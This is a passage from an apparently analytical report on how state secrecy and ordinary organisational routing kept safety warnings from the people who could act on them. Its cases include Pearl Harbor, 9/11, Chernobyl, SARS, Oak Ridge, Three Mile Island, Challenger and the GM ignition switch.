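Something similar may happen in intelligence work. National Intelligence University (2021) says American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open-source information, at times at the expense of accuracy and sharing. This is a judgement about the agencies' culture, and it does not measure how often they choose a secret source over a better public one. If the preference is common, though, agencies could overlook a safety warning based on published engineering data in favour of a weaker report with a higher classification. Classifying the warning to get it noticed would reduce the number of people who could read it.

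Related experiments found mixed reactions to secrecy, and people may trust a secret document while still distrusting a government that acts in secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two nationally representative survey experiments in which disclosures by unnamed officials could raise public support for the use of force by leading people to infer that the policy was succeeding. Respondents in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* generally disliked secret talks, especially when the government's aim was to avoid criticism at home, but were more tolerant when secrecy protected sensitive information or made agreement more likely.

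Visible redactions can make the rest of a document less convincing. Nyhan (2021) gave participants documents that contradicted a conspiracy theory. Complete documents consistently reduced belief in it, while redacted versions had a smaller effect or none. Participants seem to have drawn their own conclusions from the blacked-out passages. Tear lines produce a rewritten text without black bars, so the result may not apply to them. But an agency that releases a redacted warning cannot assume that readers will believe the part they can see.

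### How far these results reach

Most of the participants were students, and the tasks were short. Leavitt's groups finished in about fifty minutes, and Stasser and Titus's students had to hand back their candidate descriptions before they met. Officials can take documents into a meeting, adjourn to check a fact, or ask for a written second opinion, and any of these steps might reveal information that a student group would miss. But officials also have careers to protect and deadlines to meet, which could make them less willing to raise doubts.

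Professionals can also judge marked reports inconsistently. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked small samples of intelligence analysts to rate reports with separate grades for source reliability and information credibility. When the two grades disagreed, the analysts were less likely to give the same report the same rating twice. An analyst may therefore rate a startling claim from a trusted source, or a plausible claim from an untried one, differently on different days. The study did not test secrecy markings, which are a different kind of label.

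None of these experiments threatened participants with punishment for telling the wrong person. Members of a hidden-profile group may say anything they know, but an official in a mixed meeting must first consider whether everyone present has the clearance and need-to-know. That should make silence more common, so the laboratory failure rates may understate the problem in classified settings. However, a legal duty to report could encourage officials to speak up.

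Few experiments vary classification itself. The secrecy-heuristic studies changed the label on a document, and Nyhan changed how much of the text people could see, but neither restricted whom participants could tell. Researchers could test such a restriction cheaply with a hidden-profile task in which participants are fined for sharing some facts with certain members. They could then compare these groups' decisions with those of groups that hold the same facts but face no fine.

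## Inquiries into warnings held back by state secrecy

Inquiries and histories show how people behave when they face real penalties for revealing a secret. In each of the five cases below, from 1941 to 2003, someone had a warning, or the facts needed to give one, that other people could have used but did not have. Secrecy mattered much more in some cases than in others, partly because some warnings had already reached people with greater power to act.

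### Pearl Harbor

By 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher. The army and navy regularly showed the translations, called Magic, to only a small group in Washington, including the President, the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy, and the heads of the two services. Couriers carried the translations in locked pouches, waited while each person read them, and took them back. The two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and Lieutenant General Walter Short of the army, were not in this group.

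On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. Translators in Washington finished the message on 9 October, but nobody sent it to Admiral Kimmel or General Short, the commanders in Hawaii. A joint committee of Congress reported in 1946 that it could not conclude that the message pointed directly to an attack, but it thought both men should have received it because it showed an unusual interest in their harbour.

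Keeping the list short protected the source, because Japan would have changed the cipher if it had learned that Americans could read it. Washington could send Hawaii a summary that hid the source, as a tear line does today, and to some extent it did. On 27 November the navy told Kimmel to treat its message as a "war warning", but the targets it named were in South-East Asia. Short received a separate army warning and prepared for sabotage. He parked his aircraft close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

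Fear of interception also slowed the last warning. On the morning of 7 December General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, read a decrypted message telling Japan's ambassadors to deliver a reply at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. He wrote a warning to the Pacific commands but did not telephone it, because he doubted that his scrambled telephone was secure. The army's radio link to Honolulu was down, so signal officers sent the warning by commercial telegraph, and Short got it hours after the attack.

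Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known argument against blaming secrecy in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She thought the main trouble was noise. Japan was also collecting reports on ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan did launch. The people on the Magic list had access to almost everything that Kimmel lacked, and they did not expect an attack on Pearl Harbor either.

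However, Wohlstetter recognised that secrecy made the noise worse. Readers who had to hand back each translation could not compare it with one from the month before. The amount of noise also depends on the reader. An official in Washington who handled reports from the whole world could easily overlook a question about berths in one harbour, but the admiral whose ships were in those berths would probably have paid attention to it.

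Kimmel later maintained that he would have acted differently if he had seen the Magic messages. An army radar station picked up the approaching aircraft at 7:02 a.m., about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer who took the report assumed they were American. If the island had been at full alert, the report would have given crews time to man their guns and some fighters time to take off. Sending the fleet to sea might have been worse than keeping it in harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took command of the fleet after the attack, argued that ships sunk by the Japanese carriers in deep water could not have been recovered. Delivering the messages would therefore probably have reduced the damage, but is much less likely to have prevented the attack.

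### The September 11 attacks

General warnings about al-Qaeda did reach senior American officials before 11 September 2001. An intelligence estimate distributed in July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed civil aviation, the White House and Wall Street among the targets at risk, according to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004). In the spring of 2001 the CIA repeatedly warned that Abu Zubaydah, a major figure in earlier plots, was planning an operation. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, relayed these reports to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and the FBI sent a message to all its field offices. But the warnings were vague. CIA analysts thought the target in one report might be Israel, or perhaps Saudi Arabia or India.

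Lower-level investigators held more specific facts, but the "wall", a set of rules and habits that separated intelligence work from criminal cases, made those facts harder to combine. The wall grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which lets a special court approve wiretaps on foreign agents under easier conditions than criminal law sets. Judges and officials worried that prosecutors would use these wiretaps to get around the ordinary rules. In July 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures to control what FBI intelligence agents could share with prosecutors.

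The procedures did not govern sharing between FBI agents, but the 9/11 Commission found that staff misunderstood them almost immediately. Agents came to believe that they could not give any information from these wiretaps to colleagues on criminal cases. Some later extended the supposed ban to all intelligence, including CIA and NSA reports that had nothing to do with the wiretaps. The NSA added a real restriction, much like originator control, by requiring permission before anyone passed its reports on Osama bin Laden's network to criminal investigators.

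Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon, attended an al-Qaeda meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. The CIA knew this, and knew that he had an American visa, but did not have him put on a watch list. The 9/11 Commission counted four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have turned their attention back to him and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi. On the last occasion, in late August, an FBI analyst working at the CIA learned that Mihdhar had entered the United States in July. Officials then added both men to the watch list.

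FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but labelled the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days to act. A New York agent on the criminal investigation into the bombing of the USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors in October 2000, asked to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him he could not, because the information came from intelligence. He replied that someday someone would die, and the public would not understand why the FBI had failed to use every resource it had.

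The rules allowed the criminal agent to help search for Mihdhar. The FBI was looking for Mihdhar because of his possible connection with the Cole bombing, so the agent could have searched for him under the bombing case, which was already open. The NSA had also approved sharing its information with criminal agents. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. Meanwhile, the search was assigned to one intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before.

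More agents might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who had used their real names in the United States. The Commission thought investigators starting on 23 August would have needed luck as well as skill. If agents had found the men, the government could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and their detention might have derailed the plot. The Commission therefore rejected the view of many FBI witnesses that agents could only have followed the men onto the planes. Derailing the plot this way would have required agents to find the men within 19 days and the other hijackers to give up or fail without them, and both are uncertain.

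The wall explains much less about the Phoenix memo. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona sent a memo to headquarters and to agents in New York, warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended compiling a list of the schools and contacting them. Managers in two headquarters units were among the addressees but did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York agents took no action. No secrecy rule barred these people from reading it, so the problem was how the memo was routed and how much attention it received.

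The Commission judged that even prompt action on the memo would not have uncovered the plot, but it might have made the FBI take more seriously the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents in Minnesota arrested in August. Congress and the courts loosened the wall after the attacks, but a change in the law alone could not have corrected the staff's existing misreading of the rule.

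### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a large Soviet design whose first unit went into operation near Leningrad in 1973. One fault in the design was that steam bubbles in the cooling water could speed up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. Another was that the emergency shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it, because of how the control rods were built.

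Each control rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, slowing the reaction, and a length of graphite hanging below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Full insertion from that position took 18 seconds. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when a descending rod replaced the water at the bottom of the core with graphite, the reaction there strengthened before the absorber arrived.

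The danger depended on how much absorbing material was already in the core, which engineers expressed as an equivalent number of control rods and called the operating reactivity margin. An emergency shutdown strongly slowed the reaction at a margin of about 30 rods, but at seven it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds, according to calculations made after the accident. A 1991 Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg reported these results. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, reprints the commission's report and gives the conclusions of an international group of nuclear safety experts.

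Specialists had learned of both faults years before, the first after an accident at the Leningrad plant on 30 November 1975. Staff were taking one turbine out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, 2024). The accident that followed damaged the reactor's fuel and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Shteynberg's commission found that unconvincing because in May 1976 an investigating group inside the responsible ministry had asked for work on how the reactor responded to steam and on its emergency shutdown.

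The table separates what the operators never learned from what the designers circulated.

| What specialists knew | What reached the staff at Chernobyl | What happened before April 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1975 accident reflected the reactor's design (1976) | Nothing about the real causes | The designers made very limited changes |
| The reactor needed a faster emergency shutdown system (1976) | No adequate warning about the slow one | Nobody installed a faster one |
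| Running with too small a reactivity margin was dangerous | Numerical limits, without the full safety reason | Operators broke the limits, including on the day of the accident |
| Dropping the rods could strengthen the reaction (1983) | A notice to RBMK plants that the designer planned to limit how many rods operators could withdraw | Nobody imposed the limit or explained the danger to operators |

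The limits on the reactivity margin show how an instruction can reach operators without the warning behind it. Officials added the limits to the regulations after the 1975 accident, Nuclear Engineering International reports. If the margin fell below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to keep power evenly distributed across the core. They did not know that a low margin could disable the emergency shutdown, so breaking the limit seemed to mean only less precise control.

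It is less clear which secrecy rule kept the 1975 findings from them. Soviet authorities treated reactor accidents as state secrets and withheld information about them even from operators. The ministry that designed the RBMK and investigated the accident also contained the nuclear safety regulator until 1984. But the IAEA group blamed a lack of communication between operating organisations and did not cite a particular classification order. Staff could also carry some knowledge between plants. Yusov and colleagues note that Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer, was training at Leningrad when the accident happened, though he did not see it.

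In the case of the rods, the designers did tell other organisations. Physicists found the effect in November and December 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wrote that more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 rods to be fully withdrawn, out of a total of 211 in unit 4.

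Nobody imposed that restriction, and it seemed to the IAEA group that the matter had been forgotten. Many specialists seem to have believed the conditions in which the rods became dangerous would never arise. The proposal was also too weak. Shteynberg's commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, when the operating rules required 15.

The commission thought the operators might not have run the reactor as they did if they had understood the danger. But the instrument that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value, so the operator probably did not know it during the critical part of the test. The IAEA group also continued to criticise the operators for changing the test on the spot and running it at 200 megawatts of heat when the plan called for at least 700.

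Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for his part in the accident, disputed such criticism in Nuclear Engineering International. On the temperature of the cooling water, for example, he argued that if a reactor could explode under conditions its operators could not avoid, explaining the danger to them was no use and the only answer was to prohibit its operation. He had an obvious interest in this argument, but the designers were indeed the decision-makers who mattered most. They could have changed the rods, and they had known of the fault for more than two years. They announced their main safety improvements less than a month and a half after the explosion.

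Secrecy therefore helps explain why the operators did not understand their reactor, but it is a much weaker explanation for why a known fault remained in it.

### SARS in Guangdong

In January 2003 a report marked "top secret" about a new kind of pneumonia reached the health department of Guangdong, the southern Chinese province where SARS first appeared. John Pomfret of The Washington Post, quoted in ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*, reported that it arrived from a government health committee on 27 January. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang wrote in 2004 that it then lay unopened for three days because no official authorized to read it was available.

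The sources disagree about where the document came from. Heritage Foundation's *An American Response to China's SARS Failures* cites the same newspaper but says that Beijing sent the document, and concludes that health authorities in the capital knew of the disease by that date. Huang describes a report by experts from the national health ministry and the province. In every version the provincial department had to wait to read the document, but the versions differ on how much national officials already knew.

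Huang traces the marking to China's state-secrets rules, under which an infectious disease outbreak stayed secret until the health ministry, or a body it authorised, announced it. When someone finally read the report, the department sent a bulletin to hospitals. Few health workers saw the bulletin, because most were on holiday for the Lunar New Year, which fell on 1 February.

Early notice could have helped hospitals a lot. Two patients in Heyuan had already infected several health workers by 2 January, and a warning before the holiday could have led others to isolate patients and wear protection. If cases doubled every ten days, a figure assumed for illustration, a three-day delay would mean about 23 percent more cases by the time precautions began. But the province made reporting of the disease compulsory on 3 February, so officials acted soon after they read the document.

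Other restrictions probably did more harm than the three-day delay. Jamestown Foundation's *SARS and the Chinese Media* quotes a judgement that, because of the cover-up, the world lost at least three months in which public health measures could have stopped the disease in Guangdong. Doctors in the province had noticed the disease by mid-November, yet in January an official newspaper ran a headline dismissing reports of an unknown virus in Heyuan as a rumour. The World Health Organization did not issue its global alert until 12 March.

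Much of this was censorship, which, unlike classification, stops people from publishing what they already know. In *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), the Congressional-Executive Commission on China blamed the global spread of the disease on rules that let ordinary citizens publish only with the patronage of someone politically secure. Such rules also deprive officials of an independent source to check their subordinates' reports against. A biographer of two of China's leaders told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership realised during the outbreak that it was getting information late (*Rosy Reports From Underlings Leave Chinese Leaders in the Dark*).

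Opening the report on 27 January would probably have protected some hospital staff and their patients. But there is little reason to think it would have prevented the epidemic while the government still controlled what the public and foreign health agencies could learn. By 30 April, the epidemic had reached 3,460 cases and 159 deaths in China.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The last case had a better outcome. During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the first atomic bombs. The army hid the plant's purpose from most of its workers. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, wrote in his memoirs that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

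Most of what follows comes from the recollections of the physicist Richard Feynman, who described the events in a 1975 lecture and again in his 1985 memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*. Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving containers of uranium dissolved in water. They told him they would handle the purified material in the same way. Segrè realised that enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby.

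Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and thought they were safe because they would never keep that much together. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. A chain reaction in a solution therefore needs far less uranium than a bomb does. The secrecy that protected the bomb's design also kept the staff from learning the physics they needed to store the material safely.

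Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and arrangements and sent Feynman to explain them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told him that if the officers refused to let him brief the staff, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there were fully informed. Feynman recalled that the officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Engineers at the plant learned how neutrons behave and began to redesign the process.

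The exception was narrow, since the engineers needed to know about neutrons and storage but not about the bomb's design or the date of its use. Groves's rule had allowed this from the start, because handling uranium safely was part of their job. The officers applying the rule misjudged what the job required, and they did not know the relevant physics themselves. Oppenheimer's message also meant that the officer in charge would have to take responsibility for an accident if he kept the staff uninformed.

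Feynman told this story some thirty years later, with himself as the hero, so the dialogue and the speed of the decision deserve some caution. The physical danger was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. The industry understood the hazard well by then, which suggests that the wartime warning reduced the risk but did not remove it.

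### Disasters, hindsight and secrets that worked

These cases were selected twice. Investigators and historians noticed them because something went wrong or nearly did, and this report includes them because secrecy played a part. Perrow's objection to Turner's work on disasters applies to both selections. An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose secrecy blocks the warnings about 100 of 1,000 real dangers. Half of those 100 dangers end in disaster, compared with 5 percent of the 900 whose warnings get through.

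That gives 50 disasters with a blocked warning and 45 without. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find a blocked warning in 53 percent of them, although secrecy blocked just 10 percent of all warnings. If blocking made no difference to the outcome, blocked warnings would appear in about 10 percent of disasters, so secrecy is harmful in this example. The investigator cannot show that from the 53 percent alone. They also need to know how often secrecy blocks warnings when nothing goes wrong, and inquiries seldom collect that figure.

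The 9/11 Commission acknowledged the problem of hindsight, quoting Wohlstetter on how clear a signal becomes after the event. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and the United States had put orders of magnitude less effort into countering them than into containing Serbia in the late 1990s. An official who left the Phoenix memo unread in July was neglecting one report among many about a threat the country did not yet treat as major.

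Inquiries rarely examine cases where secrecy worked. Japan kept using the diplomatic cipher behind the Magic decrypts throughout the war, and its ambassador in Berlin used it to send home descriptions of German defences in France before the Allied landings of 1944. Giving Magic to more people in 1941 might have helped Kimmel, but it might also have led to a leak that deprived the Allies of those reports. Nobody can estimate with any confidence how many lives wider distribution would have saved or lost.

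Secrecy can also distort the inquiry itself. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the Chernobyl accident to an improbable series of rule violations by the operators, and the IAEA group found this plausible. The experts did not mention the fault in the control rods, although reports to a Soviet government commission had described some of the reactor's design defects by early June. They acknowledged the rod effect in 1987, after Western analysts had apparently worked it out. In its published account, the group put most of the blame on the operators, who had never received a proper explanation of the danger, and it did not publish revised conclusions until 1992.

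## Inquiries into warnings lost without classification

Inquiries into a reactor accident, a space shuttle launch and a faulty car part each found that warnings not covered by any secrecy law had failed to reach people who could have acted on them. Comparing these cases with those involving state secrecy helps to separate the damage done by secrecy from that done by the ordinary routing of warnings.

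### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling circuit. The operators concluded that the circuit had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. About half the reactor's core melted.

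Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the manufacturer saw what could have happened at full power, and their warning passed between departments for more than a year.

| Date | Who had the warning | What they did |
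|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1977 | Operators at Davis-Besse | Stopped the emergency pumps while the valve was stuck open |
| 1 November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Wrote to seven managers, proposing that the company tell operators when to leave the pumps running |
| 10 November 1977 | Frank Walters, in the department that served customers | Replied that the operators had acted correctly, given their training |
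| 9 February 1978 | Bert Dunn, who ran the analysis of emergency cooling | Wrote to the licensing manager that the matter was very serious |
| 3 August 1978 | Donald Hallman, in the customer department | Asked another manager, Bruce Karrasch, whether Dunn's advice could damage a plant by filling the circuit completely |
| 28 March 1979 | Operators at Three Mile Island | Cut back the pumps, having received no new instruction |

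President Carter's Kemeny Commission found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) that a senior engineer's warning "fell between the cracks". The commission thought the warning could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it.

The warning was lost because the company had no rule making someone responsible for deciding the question by a fixed date. Dunn's group understood the cooling problem, the customer department could write to the plants, and Karrasch's group could judge side effects. Hallman's question was reasonable, but while it went unanswered, each department could believe that another was responsible for the next step. Kelly may have made this worse by writing to seven people, since each could assume that one of the others would act.

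In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report that raised a similar concern. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never told its customers about the report. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, and it did not tell customers about those failures either. The Kemeny Commission found that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had disregarded earlier warnings too.

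An instruction from the manufacturer might still have been lost at the plant. Technical analysts with no nuclear background screened reports of experience at other plants, and routing the reports sometimes took several months. The person who reviewed them for the training department often needed several more months, and the department held one two-hour class a year on the subject. The plant's owner had also misinterpreted a 1978 analysis by Babcock & Wilcox and copied the mistake into an emergency procedure. Thirteen months was probably long enough for a clear instruction to reach the operators, but it could have arrived late or garbled.

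### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA divided responsibility for launches into four levels. Jesse Moore at headquarters was Level I, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, was Level II. Project managers were Level III, including those at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama who managed the boosters. Contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, were Level IV.

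Marshall engineers had objected to the joint years before. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos that his superior, John Miller, signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, the boosters' chief engineer, in January 1978 and January 1979. Investigators found no reply from Eudy, and Thiokol apparently received neither memo.

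Marshall's managers eventually accepted Ray's main point, that they could not rely on the second O-ring as a backup. In December 1982 they changed the joint's rating from 1R, which meant a backup existed, to 1, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. However, most problem reports on the joint still carried the old rating, including one from five weeks after the accident.

Changes to the reporting rules made it less likely that Aldrich's office would hear of the problem. Until March 1983, Level III had to tell Level II about every problem with flight-critical hardware. A revision that month limited the duty to hardware that several parts of the shuttle shared and to the points where those parts met. The safety director at Johnson, who proposed the change, later said he had wanted to streamline the system for routine operations. Marshall still sent monthly problem reports to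 a long list of people in 1984 and 1985, but the Rogers Commission found that only one copy went to Johnson. That copy went to a flight control engineer, and Aldrich's office was not on the list.

A separate procedure required managers to log unexpected events in flight as anomalies and send them to Level II for review. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered that system. Only one of the first nine flights had such damage in the joints between booster segments, but more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, did. Marshall had the data, but nobody there put them together and noticed the trend.

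In 1985 hot gas damaged both seals in a nozzle joint, and Marshall placed a launch constraint on later flights, a formal finding that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's written rules required project offices to tell Level II about any launch constraint, but neither Aldrich nor Moore learned of this one.

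Moore did hear about erosion at a review in July 1985. Project managers assured him that testing the joints at higher pressure would reduce it, but the higher pressure was probably blowing holes in the putty that protected the seals. Their assurance left him less worried than he should have been.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the next morning would be far colder than at any previous launch. They doubted that stiff, cold rubber would seal the joint in time. The Rogers Commission established from testimony that their objection reached Marshall within hours but went no further.

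At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol described the problem to Marshall's managers by telephone. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, recommended alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, later confirmed that he had decided against it. During a second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Mulloy challenged its reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director for engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

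Thiokol's managers left the call at about 10:30 p.m. to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching.

Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to say that storms were keeping the recovery ships away from the area where the boosters would fall, and that NASA might lose some parachutes. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He later told the inquiry that they were "a Level III issue" and that the launch had not violated any of the launch commit criteria, NASA's written conditions for going ahead. Those criteria included an advisory limit on weather in the recovery area, but none on the temperature of the joints. Because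 of this reporting threshold, Aldrich heard about the parachutes but not about the O-rings.

The same gap kept another clue from being reported the next morning. The crew inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 8 degrees Fahrenheit near the bottom of the right booster, but no criterion covered surface temperature.

At about 5 a.m., Mulloy and Reinartz also told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore before the shuttle took off at 11:38 a.m. He later explained that this was "not the reporting channel", since Reinartz reported directly to Aldrich. He was probably right about the formal reporting lines.

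The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have waited for 53 degrees. But witnesses had good reason to say this after seven people had died, and another warning that morning leaves some room for doubt, because it reached Aldrich and did not stop the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him at 9 a.m. that it could not assure him that launching with so much ice on the pad was safe. NASA's engineers judged the ice harmless, and Aldrich went ahead. Thiokol's warning might have carried more weight, because Thiokol had named a temperature and Rockwell's objection was vague.

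### Did Challenger's managers knowingly break the rules?

Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that Marshall's managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Many people had concluded from the inquiry that the managers knew the danger and bent the rules to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan began her research with a similar suspicion but came to reject it. Even the waivers that looked like rule-breaking were an official procedure. After each flight with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and recorded the decision, and each acceptance became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

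The testimony gives her considerable support. The commissioners accepted that Level III managers believed the O-rings had an ample safety margin. Boisjoly, the most determined opponent of the launch, had himself presented a reason to keep flying in normal temperatures, and he could not quantify his concern about the cold when Marshall's managers asked him to. Hardy and Mulloy asked Thiokol to send its final recommendation in writing, which people trying to hide something would be unlikely to do, although managers expecting blame might also want a written record.

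Her account fits the launch constraint less well, because a rule required Marshall to report it and the centre did not. The commissioners also thought Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems inside the centre and solve them there. Both readings may be partly right. People who honestly think a danger is small will see little reason to report it, and may become careless about rules that require it.

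By the time Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, Thiokol had officially withdrawn its objection, so a rule requiring Mulloy to report open objections would not have applied. For this warning to reach Aldrich, NASA would have needed a rule requiring managers to report serious disagreements upward, even settled ones.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the airbags lost power. GM did not recall the cars until 2014.

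The former federal prosecutor Anton Valukas investigated the delay in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. GM paid for the investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*, and his law firm already served as outside counsel to the company.

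GM opened its first formal problem report on the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt in November 2004 and labelled it a non-safety issue. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, quotes Valukas as explaining that staff generally thought a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* reports that GM treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience" and therefore gave it much less attention.

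The report, labelled a convenience problem, went to committees that weighed changes to cars already in production. Valukas found that one of them included engineers from across the vehicle because GM expected them to recognise when a fault in one part affected another. That committee might have connected the switch with the airbags, but GM closed the report in March 2005 without a fix, mainly because of cost and the time a new part would take. The label helped keep the danger hidden, since a company investigates a convenience problem too lightly to discover that it is dangerous.

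In December 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin advising customers to take heavy items off their key rings. The bulletin left out the word "stall", which staff thought might attract the regulator's attention, so dealers had a remedy without a clear account of the danger. DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in April 2006, but GM gave it the same part number as the old one. Investigators later struggled to understand why newer cars did not have the problem, and for years they did not compare the two switches.

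In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper wrote in a crash report that the ignition switch had probably kept the airbags from opening. GM's legal department had a copy that year, but the company's engineers still had no explanation for the airbag failures in 2011, when a meeting with GM's lawyers led to another investigation.

By then the problem had passed through what Valukas called "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not identify anyone responsible for deciding. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* also quotes his finding that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Without notes, an engineer who joined the investigation later could not learn what people had discussed at earlier meetings.

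The lawyers were also handling claims from crashes. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and in 2013 an engineer working for her family found that GM had changed the switch. Outside lawyers warned GM that juries might award punitive damages, but GM's own lawyers failed to heed the warning, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014). GM settled the Melton case for $5 million in September 2013.

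The general counsel, Michael Millikin, did not learn about the switch until February 2014. In-house lawyers needed his approval only for settlements above $5 million, so the Melton case fell just within their authority. Because the threshold applied to each claim separately, they could have settled ten deaths for $500,000 each without his approval, even though the danger showed in the pattern across claims. Attorney-client privilege did not stop the lawyers from telling him, because he was their boss and the company's own lawyer.

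The label also delayed GM's report to the government. American carmakers must notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, and GM had not decided that one did. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* disputes that this was an innocent mistake. It points out that stalling had led to over 300 safety recalls and that GM had lost a court case on the subject in 1976. It also criticises Valukas for ignoring 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled models that GM had reported to the regulator, though those claims were not limited to crashes traced to the switch.

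In June 2014, GM linked the faulty ignition switch to at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports that GM also dismissed 15 employees.

### Formal secrecy and ordinary routing

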